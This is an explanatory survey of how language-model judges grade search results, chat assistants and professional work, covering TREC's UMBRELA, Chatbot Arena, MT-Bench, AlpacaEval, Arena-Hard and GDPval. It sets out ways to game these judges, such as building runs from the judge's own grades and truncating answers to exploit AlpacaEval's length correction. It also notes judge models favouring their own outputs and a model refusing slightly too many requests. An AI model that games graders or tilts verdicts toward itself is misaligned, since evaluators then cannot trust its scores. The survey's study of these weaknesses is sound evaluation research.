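Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes an open-source reproduction of Bing's method. The program gives GPT-4o a query, a passage and definitions of four grades, from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing at least part of an answer). The prompt, which includes no graded examples, tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is before choosing a grade.

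*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested UMBRELA in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The study covers only the search step, with 77 runs from 19 teams on 301 topics from Bing's logs. The organisers released the topics shortly before the deadline to reduce the chance that a commercial model had already seen judgments on them.

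UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 topics. NIST's assessors worked on three smaller, separate sets of topics. For the first set, they graded the whole pool. For the second, UMBRELA first removed the passages it graded as irrelevant, which cut the pool by about 40%, and the assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. For the third, the pool was filtered the same way, but the assessors saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. The table gives Kendall's tau between rankings based on UMBRELA's grades alone and rankings based on each of these three methods.

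| Human method | Topics | All topics combined, nDCG@20 | Average of single topics, nDCG@20 | All topics combined, nDCG@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 | 0.944 |
| Filtered by UMBRELA | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.922 |
| Corrected UMBRELA grades | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 | 0.943 |

UMBRELA and the assessors often ranked systems differently on a single topic, but their rankings agreed much more closely after averaging over topics. Tau averaged 0.77 on random thirds of the fully manual topics (nine each), compared with 0.89 on all 27. Much of UMBRELA's error therefore averages out. It is unclear from these figures how much of the remaining disagreement would persist with hundreds of topics.

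The assessors were also stricter than UMBRELA, so scores based on their grades are not directly comparable with scores based on UMBRELA's. Of the passages that UMBRELA gave the top grade, the assessors gave 263 the same grade and 384 the next grade down. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a document on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor judged the document irrelevant.

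Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual grading for measuring a run's overall effectiveness in tests like TREC, and that having people check or correct its work brings no obvious benefit. The second conclusion is weaker because the methods involving people were each used on different topics. The researchers also had no money or time for a second assessor to grade the same topics, so there is no human-human baseline for the 0.89 correlation. Voorhees's figure of 0.938 for human assessors is only a rough substitute because it comes from other systems and topics.

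### The ceiling and circularity objections

Soboroff, who works at NIST and co-authored the 2024 comparison, argues that a judge model sets an upper limit on what a test can measure. An answer key gets a perfect score when graded against itself, and a system that correctly finds a passage the key wrongly marks as irrelevant loses points. Human keys have the same limit, but he considers human judgment the proper ideal for systems meant to help people search. If a language model wrote the key, a better model released the next year could score worse than the one that wrote it.

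A flawed key can still rank systems correctly if its errors are unrelated to theirs. Suppose passages are either relevant or not, and the key is wrong about 10% of them. A perfect system agrees with the key on 90% of passages. A system that is right about 80% of passages, with unrelated errors, agrees on 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so the perfect system still scores higher. But a system that chooses its passages with the same model that produced the key agrees on 100%, and scores above the perfect system despite being wrong about 10% of passages. The key's errors distort rankings most when systems share them, which is likely when developers build search systems on the same few language models.

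Soboroff allows an exception for a judge with more information than the systems it tests, such as a judge trained on human grades for the test topics. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early statement of the circularity objection, suggests another possible defence, that a judge model may be too expensive to use as a search engine. But it notes that this defence fails if a system uses the judge only to reorder a few promising documents (*reranking*).

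In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) describe a run that Clarke's team built from language model judgments for the 2024 track. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth when UMBRELA did the grading and 28th when human assessors did. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so keeping the judge's exact prompt secret would offer little protection against such runs.

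Reranking with a language model can also produce real improvements. Another of the team's runs reranked the track's baseline and moved it from ninth to fourth place under human grading and from seventh to third under UMBRELA. Honest teams therefore have good reason to use the same methods, and banning these methods would exclude useful systems.

Clarke and Dietz reranked every submitted run with UMBRELA's own grades to see what would happen if everyone did so. The runs improved under human grading, but twelve of them scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA and only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. This is the worst case, because the systems and the judge share every error. Some of the drop in tau may come from the systems having become more alike and therefore harder to rank, but that would not explain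 the inflated scores.

### Agreement among the best systems

Researchers who reuse a TREC collection usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz point out that a high tau over all systems is weak evidence that such comparisons are reliable, since weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones. They recalculated tau for the systems that ranked highest under human grading.

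| Systems compared | Tau, runs as submitted | Tau, all runs reranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not given |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Seventy-five systems form 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that UMBRELA and the assessors order about 150 of them differently. The top 20 systems form 190 pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means that they order about 47 of those differently. Pairs within the top 20 therefore make up 7% of all pairs but about 30% of the disagreements.

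These figures don't show that UMBRELA is worse than a second human panel would be. The best systems have similar scores, and different assessors would also change the order of some of them. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that noise could explain some of the differences, since people graded only 27 topics and the scores have no error bars. The negative value for the top five is especially weak evidence, because a random ordering of five systems would give a tau of −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a run that falls from fifth to 28th.

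A second set of human grades for the same topics would show how much of the disagreement about the top-ranked systems is specific to the judge model. Without those grades, a new system's narrow lead in UMBRELA's grades is poor evidence of progress.

### TREC in 2025 and 2026

The organisers of the RAG track continued to defend automatic judgments after the 2024 dispute, mainly with new data. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that they replaced the single judge with an ensemble that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. NIST's assessors graded documents for 22 of the 105 topics. The two methods ranked the 46 search runs similarly, and the organisers call the automatic one a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation at the run level.

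In the published nDCG@30 scores, people and models agreed on the top ten runs and on first and second place, but they put 11 of the 45 pairs within that top ten in opposite orders, a tau of 0.51. In ten of those 11 pairs, the human-graded scores differed by less than 0.013. With 22 topics, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the low tau among these runs may reflect near-ties more than a biased judge.

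The track also evaluated written answers by checking them for *nuggets*, the pieces of information a good answer should contain. Agreement with the fully manual method on essential nuggets was weakest when models did everything, including choosing the relevant documents. It was better when people chose the documents, and best when people also edited the nuggets and a model only checked whether the answers contained them.

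Automating even that last step raised the scores of all 20 runs that NIST's assessors checked by hand, by 0.03 to 0.16 and about 0.09 on average. One run rose from 0.30 to 0.46 and another only from 0.22 to 0.25, so subtracting a constant would not make the two sets of scores comparable.

An ensemble may be harder for a search system to exploit than a single known judge, but its members can share errors. Fröbe and colleagues (2025), cited in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026), found that language models agree with one another about relevance more than they agree with people. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes a way to generate nuggets automatically, offers some evidence for another defence. It reports that tying nuggets to specific documents and using a different family of models protected the method in one test of circularity.

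Other 2025 tracks used people in different ways. In the Million LLM track, systems predict which language models can answer a question well. The organisers had planned for NIST's assessors to label the models' answers, but *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that NIST instead supplied reference answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared the models' answers with them. A track on judging the trustworthiness of news kept human grading and added a judge model for later systems. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that the judge model's rankings had a tau of 0.872 with the human rankings for written reports, but only 0.678 for suggested questions.

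TREC's 2026 Auto-Judge track tests judge models. Its coordinators include Dietz and Clarke, according to NIST's *Call for Participation*. Teams submit judges that score the runs from other tracks, and the organisers will compare the results with human assessments after the November conference. Submissions are due on 14 October, according to TREC Auto-Judge. The organisers also plan to keep working copies of the judges so that researchers can test them against attacks devised later.

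These checks still require people to grade documents. In its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026), NIST says it tries to support manual assessment for as many tracks as possible but cannot predict its resources.

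## Chat assistants ranked by judge models in place of human votes

TREC pays trained assessors to grade documents, but the human ratings used as the standard for chat assistants come mostly from volunteers who vote on Chatbot Arena. Developers who cannot wait for thousands of votes use benchmarks in which a judge model compares the assistants' answers. The main evidence for these benchmarks is that their rankings resemble the Arena's, so their validity depends partly on what the Arena's votes measure.

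### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the voting procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question, then picks one of two anonymous answers or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the team filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker. The team asks for comparisons rather than scores because it would be hard to get so many strangers to apply one scale consistently. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

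A model's raw share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to meet. The Arena therefore fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each chat model m a strength ξₘ such that

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₙ − ξₘ))

and chooses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose model A has a strength of 1.2 and model B a strength of 0.7. Since e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, A should win 1/1.61, or 62%, of their contests. The leaderboard rescales the strengths as in chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A's lead is then about 87 points.

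Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains how the team, by then called LMArena, keeps scores comparable over time. The team fixes one old model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114 points in every recalculation. This anchors the scale but doesn't correct for changes in voters' tastes. If users come to prefer chattier answers, Mixtral stays at 1114 and the scores of chattier models rise, even if none of the models has changed.

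### MT-Bench and the first comparison with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* introduced MT-Bench in 2023 as a fixed set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and maths. GPT-4 judged the answers in two main ways:

- In *pairwise* mode, the prompt gives GPT-4 a question and two answers and asks it to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 writes a short comparison and then chooses A, B or a tie. The prompt also tells it to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.
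- In *single-score* mode, GPT-4 sees one answer and rates it from 1 to 10. A system's MT-Bench score is the average of 160 ratings.

Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgments than comparing pairs when there are many systems, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. But according to the paper, absolute scores would probably shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed.

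To check GPT-4's judgments against people's, the researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. The table shows how often two judges agreed about answers to the first part of a question.

| Judges compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single scores) and a person | 60% | 85% |
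| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The paper's headline claim, agreement above 80%, comes from the last column, which leaves out about a third of the comparisons, including those in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement is much lower, but GPT-4 in pairwise comparison still agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other.

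Agreement also varied around the average, depending on the models being compared. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of verdicts when two models were close in quality and on nearly all of them when one was far better. The models tested in 2023 ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy, unlike a developer's choice between two versions of the same model.

### Position, length and self-preference bias

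*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, to get pairs of similar quality, and showing each pair to judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs and chose whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude-v1 chose the first answer on 75%. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not tell the answers in some pairs apart.

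Evaluators usually correct for position bias by running the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. They can also randomise the order, which needs only one run per comparison. Single verdicts are then still biased, but the bias benefits each system equally often, so it pulls win rates towards 50% without favouring either system.

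Newer judge models still need this correction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight of them on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers whether or not they contain more information. To measure it, the MT-Bench researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. In the 2026 test, which added a harmless stock passage instead, the bias rate was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. A judge that resists obvious padding may still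 prefer long answers in general, and evaluators usually correct for this with a statistical adjustment.

*Self-preference bias* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers or those of its model family. It is hard to measure because the answers the model prefers may be better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compared judge models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the paper considered its data too limited to establish whether the models had this bias.

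In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), three judge models each compared four systems' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when it judged itself. But Mistral Large also gave the other three systems win rates about seven points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only about six of the 13 extra points it gave itself look like self-preference. All three judges ranked the five systems, including GPT-4 Turbo, in the same order.

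A common way to reduce a single judge model's bias is to use a panel of different models, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tested against Arena rankings. Li, Chiang and colleagues found in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than Arena users did and Claude models lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.965 with the Arena's, compared with 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.952 for Gemini alone.

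Panels help less when their members make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. Yang, Hou and Yang collected repeated verdicts from one MiniMax model and found that the errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.71. Under the beta-binomial model they used, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the majority's accuracy from 84% to about 75.5%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

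### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives a system 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the average probability that the judge assigns to the system's answer being better. The designers originally did not correct for length because human raters favoured long answers too. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could use length to raise their scores in ways that probably would not have worked with human raters. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

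They therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They began by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that system m beats baseline b on instruction x is

P(m wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

with logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Each term represents a possible reason for winning:

- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference between the two models.
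- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length for this system. The function tanh levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms let a system do relatively better or worse on difficult ones.

The next step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

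length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

Suppose a system has a general difference of −0.4 and a length effect of 0.8, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, so the sum is 0.21 and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Without the length term, the chance is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the system appeared better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

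The method estimates the difficulty of the instructions once and fits the remaining coefficients separately for each system. Adding a new system therefore does not change any existing score, which makes the method suitable for a long-running series of evaluations.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was told to be concise or detailed. Some systems that wrote short answers rose sharply in the ranking, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gained 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 systems. That increase had a p-value of 0.07, so it is weaker evidence for the correction than the reduced sensitivity to length.

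The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that beat the baseline and were about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, their raw win rate was 3.7%, but their corrected rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

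A more basic limitation is that the regression cannot separate padding from useful detail. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate still rose from 18.2% for its concise answers to 30.3% for its detailed ones. This increase may come partly from leftover length bias and partly from better answers.

### Arena-Hard and the separation of similar models

A benchmark can have a high rank correlation with the Arena and still fail to tell similar models apart, so Li and colleagues added two measures when they built Arena-Hard. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. *Agreement with confidence* compares the benchmark with the Arena on each pair of models. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate the models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them.

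The table covers 20 leading models of April 2024.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with the Arena | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |

Twenty models form 190 pairs, and MT-Bench separated only about 43 of them, despite a rank correlation of nearly 0.90. (If the average ran over all pairs, agreement could not exceed separability, so the published agreement figures presumably leave out pairs that the Arena itself does not separate.)

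Separability measures precision, which is a form of reliability. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would separate many models with high confidence, so separability has to be read together with agreement. Agreement, in turn, depends on the quality of the Arena's ranking.

Much of Arena-Hard's advantage seems to come from its questions. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 Arena prompts, sorted them into about 4,000 topics, and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They kept 500 prompts from 250 high-scoring topics. In a test of the same method on another collection of conversations, model rankings based on 250 selected prompts had a rank correlation of 0.915 with the Arena's, compared with 0.455 for 250 random prompts.

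For each prompt, the judge model compares a system's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale, once in each order. That makes 1,000 verdicts per system, at a cost of about $20. Arena-Hard can adjust scores for length and markdown formatting (headers, bold text and lists). Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this adjustment, but lowered it slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8, with the adjustment.

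The paper's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human preferences, but that figure applies when both Arena-Hard and the Arena's votes on hard English prompts are adjusted for style. The correlation with the ordinary English ranking is 93.2%, as shown in the table.

The current version, Arena-Hard 2.0, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. Because the questions and judges are new, its scores are not directly comparable with the first version's. Both judges date from 2025 and may struggle to assess answers from stronger systems. In the earlier MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately.

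### From correlation with the Arena to validity

A high correlation with Arena rankings supports using a benchmark to predict those rankings. Using the benchmark to measure answer quality also requires assuming that Arena votes track quality.

Chiang and colleagues tested the reliability of users' votes by having graduate students fact-check the answers in 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. Users agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79% of cases in one set and 90% in the other. The researchers attribute most of the gap between these rates to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama in 79% of contests, close to the 81% from users' votes but below the 87% and 89% from the two students' votes.

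Style also affects the votes. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the Arena's scores for length and markdown, the ranking changed. LMSYS, which ran the Arena at the time, was responding to complaints that the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked too high and Claude too low. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* points to GPT-4o-mini's many lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. A refusal is a difference in substance, so adjusting for style would not explain the whole gap.

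*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone because newer models seemed more expressive. Chen, Chiang and Li caution that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may simply go along with better answers. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, which used deliberately flawed answers, raters scored answers with factual errors less harshly than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

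If voters and judge models both favor the same stylistic features, their rankings will correlate more closely without either becoming a better measure of quality. Arena-Hard adjusts both rankings for style, but any feature left out of the adjustment can still raise the correlation.

The voters are also self-selected. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) adds that the vote data it uses does not identify voters, so one person may account for many votes. A hospital or a law firm has little reason to assume its staff would rank the models the same way.

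Developers' behaviour can distort the ranking too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling of the contests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises that study as finding that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result, and that the Arena showed closed models more often than open ones, which gave their makers more data. Selecting the best result inflates scores even without cheating. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high.

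A correlation measured on older models may not hold for newer ones. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.98 over 38 systems of mixed quality, but 0.92 over the 20 leading models in the Arena-Hard study. The drop may come only from the narrower range of quality, as with the top search runs at TREC, but the lower figure is the relevant one for developers comparing leading models.

Of the judges that Yang, Hou and Yang tested, mimo-v2-pro matched individual Arena votes most often, agreeing with 74.2% of about 2,000. GPT-4 reached 87% in 2023, but that figure excluded ties and contests in which GPT-4 contradicted itself, so the two are not comparable. Careful students agreed with users in only 73% to 83% of cases, so a judge that matched the votes much more closely might be reproducing users' mistakes.

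Judge models perform differently on tests with known right answers. In *JudgeBench* (2024), where judges pick the objectively correct answer of two, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's prompt was right 56.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Judges have since improved on at least some tests of this kind. In 2026, GLM-5.1 reached 90% on LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks more polished. But it was not the best judge at predicting Arena votes, so an evaluator who selects a judge model by how well it predicts those votes may pass over one that is better at recognising the right answer.

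## GDPval and the automated grading of professional work

GDPval tests how well AI systems do professional work. Chatbot Arena's anonymous volunteers could not reliably judge a legal brief or an engineering drawing, so OpenAI hired raters from the occupations concerned. It also built a judge model to imitate these experts and published how often the model agreed with them. The model agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but this result is hard to interpret because the experts often disagreed.

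### Comparison by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished product an expert made in response. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for handling reservations, as a formatted PDF with screenshots. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, and the published results cover only these.

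To grade a model, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable beats or ties with the human one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models in the paper, at 47.6%.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model required roughly 2,000 hours of expert work.

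The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style, so experts could have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes, Claude by its use of the first person, and Grok because it sometimes referred to itself by name.

Experts also disagreed about which deliverable was better. When OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

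### How the automated grader works

The automated grader is a judge model based on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. OpenAI trained it to compare deliverables as experts do. According to the 2026 conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, the grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric.

The grader has no internet access, so it cannot check a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks. It handles sounds other than speech poorly, and it lacks some of the fonts that human experts used. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons and left them out when it measured agreement, so the published agreement figure covers only the 208 tasks it considered gradable.

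The missing fonts could also bias the grader in the remaining tasks. If a professional's document renders worse for the grader than it did for the experts, the error always favours the model.

To calculate agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues code each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if it prefers the human one and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict H and an automated verdict A on the same deliverable,

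agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

Agreement between two verdicts scores 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if one is a tie and the other is a win or a loss, and 0 if they are opposite. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

These percentages include half credit when only one of the two verdicts is a tie, so they can exceed the share of identical verdicts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, and 55% if a tenth of the experts' verdicts were ties. The paper describes Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as less suitable for ordered scores, though both have versions designed for such scores.

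The gap looks larger after a rough correction for chance agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts agree 20.8 points more than chance, and the grader agrees with an expert 15.7 points more than chance, about three-quarters as much. The true fraction is probably lower, because chance agreement is higher for weak models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons in the paper's cost analysis, and two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. This may partly explain why expert-expert and grader-expert agreement were both highest for the weakest models.

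The automated grader agreed with human graders less often on OpenAI's more capable models than on other companies' models, where agreement came closest to the human-human baseline. The paper links this gap to self-preference, but lower agreement alone does not show that the grader scored those OpenAI models too highly.

OpenAI offers the grader because expert grading is slow and expensive, but still recommends expert comparison. It does not consider the grader "a full substitute for industry expert graders", citing its technical limits and its weaker agreement on some models.

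### What a five-point gap can mean

The five points are a difference in agreement, and the error in a model's win rate could be larger. That error depends on whether the grader's mistakes are random or favour one side.

Suppose the grader gives the same verdict as an expert, but reverses one verdict in eight at random. Ignoring ties, it would agree with a second expert 0.708 × 7/8 + 0.292 × 1/8 = 65.6% of the time. OpenAI measured almost exactly this rate, so its result is compatible with a grader that makes only random extra errors.

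The result is also compatible with biased errors. In the table, experts prefer one hypothetical model to the human professional in 40% of comparisons and the other in 32%. Both graders reverse one in eight of the experts' verdicts on each model.

| | Experts | Grader with random errors | Grader that favours B's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's win rate | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Model B's win rate | 32% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
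| Higher-ranked model | A | A | B |

With random errors, model A loses an eighth of its 40 wins (5 points) and gains an eighth of its 60 losses (7.5 points), so its win rate becomes 42.5%. Model B's rises from 32% to 36.5% in the same way. Both rates move a quarter of the way towards 50%, and A's lead shrinks from eight points to six. A still ranks above B on average, but detecting the smaller lead takes about 1.8 times as many comparisons.

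In the last column, the grader's errors on A are still random, but all its errors on B turn losses into wins, perhaps because it is biased toward B's formatting. B gains 12.5 points and overtakes A. More comparisons would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The two graders match the experts' original verdicts equally often, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish them.

Style could plausibly matter this much in GDPval. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides, but 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. A grader that paid less attention to layout than the experts do would therefore lower Claude's win rate more than GPT-5's.

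There is some evidence that the grader's errors favour GPT-5. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of an open-source collection of AI tests, reports a run of GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, scored by OpenAI's automated grader. GPT-5 scored 47.3%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. OpenAI's official leaderboard gave it 34.6%, even with ties counted as wins.

Randomly reversing one verdict in eight would raise 34.6% only to about 38%. Reaching 47.3% would require reversing about 41% of verdicts, which is close to a coin toss. But Inspect Evals used different tools from OpenAI's, and its GPT-5 may have produced better work. Experts would have to grade a sample of the same files to settle whether the gap comes from the grader or the work, and their grades could also be used to correct the automated scores.

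*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) provides clearer evidence that an automated grader can come close to human levels of agreement and still err in one direction. On business problems, the automated grader's scores were within ten percentage points of human scores in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders, but the automated grader was 6.4 points more lenient on average.

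How much a gap matters also depends on how often people disagree with each other. *MKA* (2026), Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks with many images and drawings, applies GDPval's agreement formula to individual pass/fail criteria. Its automated grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, and people agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. This 3.6-point gap is smaller than GDPval's, but MKA's grader disagreed with a person 19 times as often as a second person did, compared with about 1.2 times as often for GDPval's grader.

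High agreement on detailed criteria is also narrower than agreement on overall quality. Two raters can agree that a report contains the required table but disagree about which of two reports they would send to a client. Checklists make raters agree more often partly by leaving out such overall judgments, which GDPval's experts were free to make.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the 220 public tasks as a separate test called GDPval-AA. Instead of comparing each model's work with a professional's, a judge model compares the deliverables of two AI models, without being told which models made them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1:

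1. Each model works in the company's own software environment, with web search and the ability to run code, for up to 250 turns.
2. The company pairs deliverables for the same task, at first across a wide range of opponents and later mostly between models with similar ratings.
3. One of three judge models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash) receives the task, the reference files and both deliverables as text and images, and picks the better one. Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video.
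4. A statistical model turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, with ties counted as half a win for each side. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum setting is fixed at 1600.

Only one judge decides each comparison. Using three judges in turn reduces the effect of any one judge's bias over many comparisons, but it does not correct individual verdicts as a majority vote might. On audio and video tasks, it does not reduce the effect of Gemini's biases at all.

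The statistical model is *Crowd-BT*, a version of the Arena's Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its usual form, the probability that a judge prefers deliverable i to deliverable j is

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

where p is the Bradley–Terry probability that i is better and η is the probability that the judge reports the better one correctly. If p is 0.70 and η is 7/8, the judge prefers i 65% of the time. Crowd-BT works backwards from the 65% to the 70%, and so reverses the shrinkage that random errors cause.

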